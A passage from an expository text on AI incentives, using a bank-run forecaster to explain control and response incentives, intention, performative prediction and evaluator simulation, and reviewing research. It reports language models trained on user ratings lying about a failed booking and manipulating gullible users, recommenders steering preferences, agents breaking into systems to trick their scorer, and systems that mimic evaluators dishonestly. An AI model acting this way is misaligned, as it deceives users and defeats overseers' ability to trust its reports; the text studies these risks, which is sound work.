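A system that acts repeatedly can track and steer the same variable at different decisions. For example, the heater setting at eleven o'clock influences the temperature at noon, and the setting at noon responds to that temperature. The derivation above only rules out having both incentives for the same variable at the same decision.

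When a system makes several decisions, an incentive at one can depend on what it does at the others. Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens with 9-9, where the system enters one digit and then the other and scores 1 if the lock opens. If the first digit was 9, the second digit has a control incentive, because changing it from 9 would keep the lock shut. If the first digit was 8, no second digit will open the lock, so the second digit has no control incentive. An analysis of a fully trained system can assume that the first digit is right, but early in training it usually isn't. Carey therefore distinguishes incentives that exist whatever policy the system follows at its other decisions from incentives that exist only if that policy is optimal. As with the response test, if there is no path when the other decisions are treated as chance nodes, neither kind of incentive exists.

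Another approach is to treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note a disadvantage: we can then no longer say which of the system's actions an incentive belongs to. The approach also affects the division between tracking and steering, because the system chooses its policy before it observes anything, so every later temperature comes after the decision. By the derivation above, a temperature that has a control incentive cannot also have a response incentive. The thermostat still turns on when the room is cold, but this response is now part of its chosen policy and no longer appears as a path into the decision.

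### What counts as the score

Whether a control incentive exists depends on the choice of score as well as the choice of decision. Carey discusses a Q-learner, a program that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. In one diagram, the program's score is the reward. Its action affects the next state of the environment, and that state affects the reward, so the next state admits a control incentive. In the other diagram, the score is the program's own estimate, which depends only on the current state and the action. The action still affects the next state, but no path leads from the next state to the score, so the next state admits no control incentive.

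Both diagrams describe the same program. As Carey points out, any harmful influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the objective in the second diagram as in the first. The estimates come from experience with real rewards, so an action that produces a high-reward next state will get a high estimate. A developer who used only the second diagram could overlook this influence. When the score in a diagram is a learned estimate, it makes sense to also draw what the system learned it from.

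Carey and colleagues also warn about proxies, which are variables correlated closely enough for one to stand in for another. Suppose a diagram admits a control incentive on a user's mood but not on the user's political opinions. If the posts that produce a profitable mood also change political opinions, the recommender will choose much the same posts as it would if it had a control incentive on the opinions. The test would correctly find no such incentive, but the user's opinions would still change.

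### Side effects

Control incentives leave out effects that make no difference to the score. Suppose the outrage post gets 7 clicks and the news post 5, whatever the user's opinions are. The recommender's best choice is the outrage post, which leaves the user with extreme opinions. If we keep the outrage post but give the user moderate opinions, the clicks stay at 7. So there is no control incentive on the opinions, although every optimal policy changes them.

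A real recommender could plausibly do harm this way. Carey observes that the most persuasive videos may be ones that users would have clicked on anyway, before any change in their preferences. To cover such cases, he defines an impact incentive by comparing a variable's value under the optimal policies with its value under a baseline policy, such as always showing the news post. The variable has an impact incentive if, under every optimal policy, the difference exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one case.

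The graphical test for an impact incentive requires a directed path from the decision to the variable and one from the decision to a score. The path to the score doesn't have to go through the variable. The outrage post can therefore have an impact incentive on opinions that do not affect clicks. In the sealed bank example, the forecast affects only the score, so the outcome has no impact incentive either.

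The control test checks whether changing people's opinions is a way for the recommender to get clicks. This is useful to someone worried about deliberate manipulation, but someone worried about extremism will want a different test, because it matters little to a person whose relative has become an extremist whether the clicks depended on that change.

### Intention

Philosophers and lawyers have long distinguished what people intend from what they merely bring about, and computer scientists have tried to define the difference with causal models. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone intends to affect a variable if they would have acted differently had their action made no difference to it. More exactly, they fix a set of variables at the values that the agent's chosen action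 gives them. If some alternative action would then be at least as good, and no smaller set would do, the agent intended to affect the variables in the set.

In the recommender example with the slightly dull outrage post, the recommender shows that post, which gets 7 clicks by making the user's opinions extreme. If the opinions were going to be extreme anyway, the news post would get 8 clicks, so the recommender would show it instead. By this definition, then, the recommender intends to affect the opinions. With the very dull outrage post, the recommender shows the news post and gets 5 clicks. If the opinions were going to stay moderate anyway, the outrage post would get only 1 click, so the news post would still be better. The recommender has a control incentive on the opinions but does not intend to affect them, because keeping them moderate is not the reason it shows the news post.

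A control incentive can also be present when the gain from control is too small to explain the choice. Suppose the outrage post gets 6 clicks from a moderate user and 7 from an extreme one, and the news post gets 5 and 6. The recommender's best choice is the outrage post, and changing the user's opinions adds one click, which is enough for a control incentive. But there is no intention to affect the opinions, because the recommender would show the outrage post even if it had no effect on them, and if they were extreme anyway, the news post would still get only 6 clicks to the outrage post's 7.

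Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test their definition of intention on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. Someone who pulls the lever to save the five doesn't intend the man's death, since they would have pulled it even if he had survived. But if every death lowers the score, there is still a control incentive on the man's death, because sparing him while leaving everything else unchanged would improve the score. A system can therefore have a control incentive on a harmful side effect it would rather avoid, as well as on a result it is trying to achieve.

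In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the person pulling the lever intends the collision but not the death, but if a single variable covers both, they intend the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest that a single variable is appropriate for someone who can't even imagine hitting the man without killing him.

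In their account, what someone intends also depends on which alternatives we compare the action with. They describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when he could have taken one that pays the same and pleases his parents. Compared with taking no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her. A control incentive doesn't require choosing a comparison, because one alternative that changes the score is enough.

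Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define what it means to intend a particular outcome, rather than to affect a variable, but Ward and colleagues found a fault in this definition. Suppose users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender its best possible score whatever it has shown them. Under the definition, the recommender intends the watching while users are asleep, which it can't influence, but not the ordinary watching that its choices cause. This resembles the mistake of attributing to a chess program an incentive concerning its opponent's resignation. Ward and colleagues correct the definition by holding outcomes fixed only in the cases where the agent's choice produced them. They prove that under their version an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

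Intention provably has the same graphical test as a control incentive. A model can contain an intention to cause some outcome of X only if its diagram has a directed path from the decision through X to a score. Whenever a diagram has such a path, some model with that diagram contains such an intention. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire also destroys Alice's car. A path leads from the fire to the car, but none leads from the car to anything Bob cares about. The diagram therefore rules out both an intention and a control incentive concerning the car, even though Bob knew the fire would destroy it.

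Carey extends the result to a second version of intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask whether a rejected policy would become as good as the chosen one if it were guaranteed the same effect on X. Carey instead asks whether the chosen policy would become as bad as the rejected one if it lost its effect on X. In the example of the slightly dull post, the outrage post would get 4 clicks without the extreme opinions, fewer than the news post's 5, so the intention is present under Carey's version too. This version is closer to the control incentive, which requires only that the score change by any amount.

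Because control incentives and intentions share a test, a diagram can show that a system has neither, but it can't distinguish between them when a path exists. A control incentive concerns which policies would score best for a given objective and environment, whereas an intention depends on what a particular agent believes. Both papers on intention discuss a man called Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him in this way because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

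Ward and colleagues apply the distinction to trained systems by fixing an outcome and checking whether the behaviour changes. One of their cases is CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Earlier researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin in front of it, the program ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Programs trained with coins in many places did change course for the coin, so for them getting it was intended. Both kinds of training rewarded collecting coins, so getting the coin had a control incentive in both. When the coin was always at the far right, running right was also an optimal policy, and analysing the objective could not have revealed which of the two the program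 would learn to pursue.

The same method gave mixed results on the language model GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the method implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. It seems more likely that GPT-4 refused because the added sentence named the explosive in English, which made the subject of the instructions easier to recognize. The method requires a change that fixes one outcome without affecting anything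 else, and a sentence added to a prompt can easily have other effects.

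## When a tracking task rewards changing the world

The sealed forecaster cannot affect the bank, so it can score well only by predicting the bank's condition correctly. Now suppose that depositors read the forecast before they decide whether to withdraw. A forecast of "no run" changes nothing, and X equals N as before. A forecast of "run" frightens depositors, and a bank that would otherwise have survived then suffers a run with probability q. The score is still 1 if D matches X and 0 otherwise. The diagram gains one arrow, from D to X, creating a directed path from the forecast through the outcome to the score.

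### A forecast that depositors can read

Because of the new path, the diagram admits a control incentive on X, which is present for any q above 0. Suppose the indicator is 1 and the forecaster publishes "run". Its expected score is 27/34 + (7/34)q. The first term comes from banks that would have had a run anyway, and the second from sound banks that the forecast brings down. If we keep the forecast but give the bank the outcome that "no run" would have produced, the second term disappears, which lowers the expected score by about 0.02 when q = 0.1.

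For most values of q, this incentive doesn't change the best policy. When the indicator reads 1, "run" is the better forecast whatever q is, so q can affect the best forecast only when the indicator reads 0. After a reading of 0, there is a 1/22 chance that the bank is heading for a run. Forecasting "no run" has an expected score of 21/22, and forecasting "run" has an expected score of 1/22 + (21/22)q. "Run" is better only if q is above 20/21, or about 0.952.

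| q | Score if D = G | Score if always "run" | Best policy | Runs under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.300 | D = G | 30.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.935 | 0.650 | D = G | 33.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.963 | 0.930 | D = G | 36.3% |
| 0.98 | 0.969 | 0.986 | always "run" | 98.6% |

When q is 0.98, the best policy is to forecast a run every day. This policy ignores the indicator, so neither G nor N has a response incentive any more. The forecaster is right 98.6% of the time, the highest accuracy in the table, but its forecasts contain no information about the bank.

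The switch between policies is hard to detect from the score. When q is exactly 20/21, both policies score 0.967, but runs happen 36.7% of the time under D = G and 96.7% of the time under the constant forecast. Near that point, a slightly different estimate of q or a little noise in training could change which policy is selected, which would greatly affect depositors while barely changing the score.

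Even the policy D = G, which repeats the indicator, causes some runs. When q is 0.98, false alarms bring down sound banks in 6.9% of cases. This policy would be best even if depositors ignored the forecast, so these runs are a side effect of tracking. They also make the forecaster's record look better, because nearly every false alarm comes true.

The worse the evidence, the less influence a forecaster needs before steering beats predicting. If the indicator is right with probability a, where a is at least 0.7, always forecasting "run" does better than following the indicator once q exceeds (a − 0.3)/(0.7a). For an indicator that is right 70% of the time, the threshold is 40/49, or about 0.82. A forecaster with no indicator does best to forecast "run" once q exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. With a perfect indicator the threshold is 1, so forcing the outcome never beats predicting it. A forecaster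 that already predicts well has few errors left to remove by changing the world, so the incentive to steer is strongest on questions that are hard to predict and easy to influence.

The two definitions of intention from the previous section differ on whether the forecaster that always says "run" intends the run. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test it does not, because if the same runs were guaranteed, a forecast of "no run" would nearly always be wrong, so no other policy would do as well. By Carey's version it does, because without its effect on the bank the constant forecast would score less than 0.4, far below D = G. Carey's version seems better suited to forecasting, where the score depends on whether the output matches the world, so guaranteeing the outcome makes every other policy score worse.

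Publishing a forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose that a forecast of "run" never causes a run but prompts the central bank to rescue a failing bank with probability r. A forecaster who repeats the indicator now scores 0.9 − 0.27r, because every successful rescue turns a correct warning into an error. If r exceeds 20/27, or about 0.74, the forecaster does better to say "no run" every day and score 0.7. If r is 0.8, warnings would cut the frequency of runs from 30% to 8.4%, but the forecaster scores higher by never giving one.

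The calculations treat q as a fixed number, but depositors might learn to ignore a forecast that never varies. If that lowered q from 0.98 to 0.9, D = G would be the best policy again. Everitt and colleagues note that an analysis which holds everyone else's behaviour fixed can go wrong when others adapt. In a bank run, though, a depositor who expects others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw too, whatever the bank's condition, so even a forecast that everybody knows to be uninformative could set off a run.

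### Retraining on data that the forecast has changed

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) starts with Oskar Morgenstern, who claimed in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can allow for its own effect. Suppose the outcome is plotted against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast, and a forecast at that point comes true after publication.

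If people's reactions to forecasts change abruptly, there may be no forecast that stays correct once people react to it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecast of many cases leads to social distancing, which keeps cases low. A forecast of few cases leads to no distancing, so cases rise, and neither forecast comes true. A conditional forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever policymakers do.

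*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses "performative" for predictions that influence what they predict. In one of its examples, a lender that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response to shifting data is to retrain the model repeatedly on data collected since the last version was deployed. The paper calls a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error of any model when each is measured on the data its own deployment produces.

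Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Using our own numbers, suppose an event has a 70% chance if the model predicts 50%, and the chance rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point that the prediction exceeds 50%. A model fitted to undisturbed data predicts 70%. Publishing that prediction raises the chance to 74%, so retraining gives 74%, then 74.8%, and eventually approaches 75%. A model that predicts 75% is stable, because the event then happens exactly as often as predicted. The optimal model instead predicts 83.3%, although the event then happens only 76.7% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable model. Overstating the chance makes the prediction less accurate, but it also makes the event more predictable by moving its chance further from 50%.

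Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a simple identity to separate learning from steering. Let R(θ, φ) be the average error of model θ on the data that appear when model φ is in use. Then for any φ,

R(θ, θ) = R(θ, φ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(θ, φ)].

The first term is the model's error under current conditions, and reducing it is learning. The bracket is the change in error caused by the model's effect on the data, and making it negative is steering. Suppose D = G is in use in the published bank example, with q = 0.98. Always forecasting "run" would be wrong in 63.1% of the cases on record, but in only 1.4% of cases after deployment. This improvement comes entirely from steering, so nobody looking only at the existing records would consider the policy.

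Retraining would not find this policy either. Under D = G, runs follow almost every reading of 1 and 4.5% of readings of 0, so D = G again fits the records best, whatever the value of q. But always forecasting "run" is also stable when q is above 10/21, or about 0.48, because runs then follow most readings of 0 as well. With q at 0.6, a forecaster that started out predicting a run every day would score 0.72 and would keep that policy after retraining, although D = G would score 0.942. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a model generates there never favor a different model.

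Retraining can still change the world a great deal. Suppose the forecaster has no indicator and publishes a probability p, and a sound bank then suffers a run with probability 0.98p. The overall chance of a run is 0.3 + 0.686p. If the forecaster starts by publishing 30%, runs occur 51% of the time. After retraining it publishes 51%, runs occur 65% of the time, and further retraining brings the forecast to 95.5%, which is accurate. Each round fits the forecaster to data it can no longer affect, so it is never rewarded for causing a run. The result is almost as bad for depositors as the optimal forecast of 100%.

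Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, by a statistical standard, no matter how the predictions influence them. He adds that such predictions are often undesirable. The forecaster that settles at 95.5% illustrates the problem, because it would pass a check of its accuracy.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining converges if the model's influence on the data is weak enough relative to the curvature of the error function, and that stable and optimal models are then close together. Hardt (2026) considers strong influence in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He assumes that the average outcome is a "stable signal", which the model does not affect, plus β times the model's prediction. One of his examples is a video platform that displays videos more prominently if their predicted watch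 time is higher.

Suppose a video's quality alone earns it 2 minutes of watch time, and each predicted minute adds 1.5. Plain retraining predicts 2 minutes, then 5, then 9.5, and the predictions grow without limit. Hardt adds a penalty δ on the square of the prediction, which divides every prediction by 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the prediction settles at 4 minutes, and a video with twice the quality settles at 8. Retraining then recovers the videos' relative quality, even though the platform's influence is stronger than the signal. However, viewers watch the first video for 8 minutes, twice the prediction.

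Hardt's formulas show that the result is weaker if some videos respond to promotion more than others. If each predicted minute adds 1.8 minutes for another video of the same quality, its prediction settles at 10 minutes instead of 4. The platform then promotes that video more because it responds more to promotion, so quality no longer explains its ranking. The platform will favour such videos even though nothing in this process rewards it for looking for them.

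### Which training methods find the reward for steering

A company that tries out several models and keeps the one that does best after deployment is doing more than retraining. *Performative Power* (2022) points out that a firm optimising in this way does at least as well as one that learns from fixed data, because it can push people towards more predictable behaviour. In the bank example with q at 0.98, developers who tried forecasters in separate countries and copied the most accurate one would end up with the forecaster that always predicts a run, without anyone planning it.

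In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tasks in which a learner could improve its results by changing its own future data. They compared ordinary training with population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learning method would find that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner behaves that way.

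In one task, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other certain in the next round. In another task, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now but gains it a point in the next round, and the developers want it to consider only the present round and defect. Ordinary training almost always produced the intended behaviour in both tasks. Population-based training with large populations often produced learners that accepted a lower score now to make later rounds easier.

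A third method, Q-learning, failed in the prisoner's dilemma even without selection between learners, and kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The program usually repeats its previous move, so its cooperation tends to coincide with the reward for cooperating the round before. Krueger and colleagues attribute the failure to this correlation, which raises the program's estimate of what cooperating earns. Designers therefore can't rule out steering just by making a learner ignore the future.

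Rotating the learners through copies of the environment meant that a learner's sacrifice benefited whichever learner came next. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some settings with small populations. These tasks are good evidence of steering, because the learners made sacrifices for the sake of a later effect and mostly stopped when that effect no longer benefited them.

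The results from Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service are harder to interpret. A model predicts which type of article each user will click on. Users become more interested in the type shown at the top of the page, and those who like the top article are more likely to come back. Across 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, and it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Comparing learners with the same accuracy allows for the faster learning. In that comparison, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more change above it.

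The simulation guarantees that every recommender changes its users, so only the extra change could be steering. Rotating the learners should have removed the reward for changing users, but it didn't work well here, so the cause of the extra change is less certain than in the two small tasks.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised engagement with the next item, with a long-term one, which maximised total engagement. They represented simulated users' preferences as angles, initially clustered around 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose preferences moved there. They also measured how engaging the same recommendations would have been to users whose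 preferences had stayed the same, or had drifted as they would under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got about 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by showing items that users would originally have found worthless. It drove their preferences into a narrow range. The short-sighted recommender moved preferences in the same direction but less far, and only as a side effect, because it wasn't rewarded for doing so. The difference between the two is evidence of steering, because only the long-term recommender gained from what users would later prefer.

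Carroll and colleagues chose the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change users' preferences, and they warn that not all real settings are like this. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how common such steering is. In 2022, they noted that nobody had yet measured how much real recommenders manipulate users' preferences.

### Language models and thumbs up

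A chatbot trained on user ratings can raise its score by changing what users do or believe. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. They trained it over several rounds, each using conversations with the latest version of the model.

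In one setting, users ask whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they go ahead, they have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. As with the published bank forecast, the model's answer affects the user's action, which in turn affects the score. The trained model learned to leave out the harmful consequences, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that the setup is unrealistic.

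In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give a thumbs down when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. The researchers then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped lying about the booking, but it was still rewarded for avoiding a thumbs down, and it put more effort into talking users out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

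Two further settings, in which the model encourages users' self-destructive wishes or agrees with their political views, are closer to flattery because they reward the model for matching what the user already wants. The study's most important result came from the self-destructive setting, where Williams and colleagues divided users into a gullible group, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and a group who rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encourage their self-destructive wishes, while still advising the others appropriately. The trained model scored no differently from the original on benchmarks for flattery and toxic language.

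The targeted behaviour requires both kinds of incentive. The user's character has a response incentive, because the best answer depends on it, and the user's rating has a control incentive. In the bank example, better evidence makes steering less worthwhile, because it helps the forecaster predict the outcome without changing it. In the targeted behaviour, better evidence helps the model find the users it can steer. Improving a system's information can make it safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the information is about the outcome or about how to influence it.

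This experiment shows models steering simulated users. Before training, the model behaved acceptably in almost every setting. Harmful answers appeared as its score rose, and in the targeted version they appeared only with users who rewarded them. Larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. It is less clear whether the models intended to manipulate anyone. In their written reasoning, they sometimes endorsed manipulating users for the users' own good, but Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers. The researchers didn't test real users, but argue that their results matter as long as a small minority would reward harmful answers.

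### Acting to find out

A forecaster whose forecasts stay sealed can still be rewarded for acting on the world if it can influence what it will observe. Suppose it first decides whether to commission a second indicator, which is also right 90% of the time and errs independently of G. If both indicators read 1, the best forecast is "run". If they disagree, the best forecast is "no run", because runs are the less common outcome. The second indicator raises the expected score from 0.9 to 0.936.

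The new diagram has a directed path from the decision to commission the indicator, through the indicator's reading and the forecast, to the score. The reading therefore has a control incentive at the commissioning decision and a response incentive at the forecast decision. The bank's condition and the outcome still have no control incentive, as long as taking the measurement doesn't disturb the bank.

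The forecaster would give up no more of its score for information than the information would add. That is at most 0.036 for the second indicator and at most 0.1 for any amount of information, since perfect knowledge would bring its score to 1. A third independent indicator would add another 0.036 and a fourth only 0.010. These limits apply only to sacrifices that the score counts. If taking measurements doesn't lower its score, the forecaster does best to take every one that helps, regardless of the burden on others.

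Suppose the forecaster can order an audit that reveals the bank's true condition but frightens depositors into a run at 10% of sound banks. Ordering the audit would raise the forecaster's score from 0.9 to 0.93, so it is the better choice, even though it would cause a run in 7% of all cases. These runs affect the score only as forecasting errors, and the audit prevents more errors than it creates.

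A system can also gain from information about how its work is scored. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, helped investigate agents that broke into another company's systems during a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining in was to learn how their scorer worked so they could trick it.

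A forecaster that can influence the outcome may have less use for information. When the forecast is public and q is 0.98, the forecaster already scores 0.986 by always forecasting "run", so a second indicator adds only 0.008. With both indicators, the best policy is to forecast "no run" whenever both read 0, which reduces the frequency of runs from 98.6% to 43%. But if the forecaster had to give up even 0.01 of its score to get the second indicator, it would do better without it.

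## Whether the system tracks the truth or its evaluator

In the bank examples, the forecaster's score depended on what happened to the bank. Developers often can't score a system this way because they don't know the right answer. Instead, a person or program judges each answer, and the score depends on the verdict. The highest-scoring answer then depends on everything that shapes the verdict, including the judge's evidence, beliefs and mistakes.

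Suppose a regulator takes over every bank on the evening of the forecast, so nobody learns which banks would have suffered a run. A judge who trusts the newsletter scores the sealed forecast 1 if it agrees with the newsletter and 0 otherwise. As before, the newsletter repeats the indicator's reading, except on the 10% of days when its editor is in a bad mood and predicts a run. The forecaster observes both the indicator and the newsletter.

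| Policy | Score from the judge | How often the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the indicator | 0.934 | 90% |
| Repeat the newsletter | 1 | 84% |
| Always "no run" | 0.594 | 70% |

Because the verdict depends only on the newsletter, the newsletter is now requisite and the indicator isn't. The editor's mood has gained a response incentive, and the best policy is right less often than one that ignores the newsletter.

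The bank's condition still has a response incentive, because it affects the indicator, which the newsletter usually repeats. A developer who checked only whether the forecasts respond to the bank's condition would find that they do. The forecast affects nothing except the score, so the forecaster gets worse at describing the bank without gaining an incentive to steer.

### Honest answers and true answers

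In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including things its developers can't check. A variable is latent for the people asking about it if they don't observe it. The system may know more about it than they do because it has more data or makes better use of the same data. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone sends its operator a camera feed and laser scanner readings. The operator can't interpret the readings, so the drone may have a much better idea of how far away an object is.

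Their weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The developers see the same measurements, so they can reward correct answers about the temperature. Nobody measures sunshine. Sunshine affects the measurements, so a directed path leads from sunshine to the system's answers, and sunshine can have a response incentive. But no arrow leads from sunshine to the score, because developers can't reward an answer for matching something they don't know. The system's answers can therefore vary with sunshine even though training never rewards the system for reporting sunshine correctly.

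Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it is the value the system considers most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time gives an honest but untrue ruling when they make a mistake. A referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes his linesmen take bribes is also honest, since he rules as he believes.

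An answer can also be true but dishonest. If the indicator reads 0 and the newsletter predicts a run, the chance of a run is only 1 in 22. A forecaster that knows this and still answers "run" is dishonest, even if the bank really is heading for one.

Developers usually can't reward honesty directly, because they can't read a system's beliefs. They can reward true answers if they can check them reliably. Suppose video review after the match catches every wrong ruling, and the referee gains from every correct one. His best policy is to rule as he believes, so rewarding truth also rewards honesty, even though he is sometimes wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a system's observations are enough to determine the answer, then above some level of capability its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones. The bank forecaster doesn't meet this condition, because its indicator is wrong 10%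 of the time.

### An evaluator with predictable mistakes

Most evaluators are less reliable than a perfect video review. Friedl and colleagues add the evaluator's verdict E to the diagram and set the score to 1 if the system's answer D matches it. An evaluation simulator is a system that gives whatever answer its evaluator would judge true. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake about a variable Y if, for some observations o,

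argmax_y Pr(E = y | o) ≠ argmax_y Pr(Y = y | o).

In words, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth, given what the system observes. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable system is a dishonest evaluation simulator. A robustly capable system finds an optimal policy under all the conditions considered, even when the environment changes.

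The proof has two steps. First, the score rewards matching the verdict, so the optimal answer is the most probable verdict. Second, by an earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt, a system this capable must have an accurate model of its environment, so its best guess about Y is the answer most likely to be true. When the most probable verdict differs from that guess, the system gives an answer it doesn't believe.

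In the bank example, this happens when the indicator reads 0 and the newsletter predicts a run, which is 6.6% of the time. The judge is then certain to want "run", although the bank is almost certainly sound.

Some of the judge's mistakes do no such damage. Suppose the judge can find out the truth but misrecords it one time in five, at random. Repeating the indicator then scores only 0.74, but no policy scores higher, so the honest answer is still best. Random mistakes can still be learnable if they are lopsided. Suppose the judge always recognises a bank that is heading for a run but also records 60% of sound banks that way. When the indicator reads 0, the verdict is "run" about 62% of the time, so "run" is the highest-scoring answer, even though nobody can predict which sound banks the judge will get wrong.

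The theorem covers systems that reach the best possible score, and real systems fall short of that. Honesty lowers the bank forecaster's score by 0.066. If the editor were in a bad mood only one day in a thousand, honesty would lower the score by less than 0.001, which might be too small a difference for ordinary training to pick up. The pressure to simulate the evaluator therefore depends on how often the evaluator makes predictable mistakes.

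### An evaluator that makes no mistakes in training

Developers could try to avoid this by training only on questions they can mark correctly. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to say whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. The system could score perfectly in training either by saying whether the code is correct or by saying whether the engineer would call it correct. These policies differ only when the developers give the system code with subtle faults that the engineer would miss, which is the code they need help with.

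Friedl and colleagues prove that any training strategy, meaning a choice of objective, data and learning algorithm, may produce an evaluation simulator if two conditions hold. The first is that the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training conditions but would make some elsewhere. The second is that the strategy is indifferent between robustly capable systems, so that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

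The proof uses a system that gives the evaluator's most probable verdict under all conditions. In training, that verdict is always the most probable truth, so the system is optimal whether the objective is to tell the truth or to match the evaluator. An indifferent strategy could therefore produce it. Under conditions where the evaluator makes mistakes, the system repeats them. In the bank example, if training includes only days when the editor is in a good mood, the newsletter always matches the indicator, so a forecaster that repeats the indicator is indistinguishable from one that repeats the newsletter until the editor is in a bad mood.

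Friedl and colleagues treat this as a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system does well on its objective in training but competently pursues a different one in new conditions, and does badly on the original. The program that learned to run to the end of a CoinRun level and ignore the coin is another example.

In the code example, whether the simulator has misgeneralised depends on which objective we count as the original. The developers wanted the truth, but the score rewarded agreement with the engineer. A simulator that keeps agreeing with the engineer has therefore misgeneralised from what the developers intended, but not from what the score rewarded. If the developers continued training on the difficult code with the engineer's labels, they would penalise an honest system and reward the simulator.

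The theorem shows that a simulator is possible, but not that one is likely. An indifferent strategy may also produce an honest system. Whether training produces a simulator or an honest system depends on what the learning algorithm tends to favour among policies that fit the training data equally well.

### What the theorems leave possible

Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers share the same set of variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. They also assume that the system makes no mistakes about what it observes and the evaluator reasons correctly from its own evidence. These assumptions make honesty easier to achieve, so relaxing them is unlikely to help the developers. For example, a real system might represent a bank's finances in terms that don't correspond to "sound" or "unsound", and then it would be unclear what an honest answer is.

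The theorem about predictable mistakes also assumes that the answer affects only the score, so neither the weather reporter nor the code checker can gain by steering. The results also cover Scientist AI, a proposed non-agentic system.

Asking for probabilities instead of definite answers wouldn't avoid the problem. Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, such as squared error, have to compare the forecast with the actual outcome, which the developers don't know.

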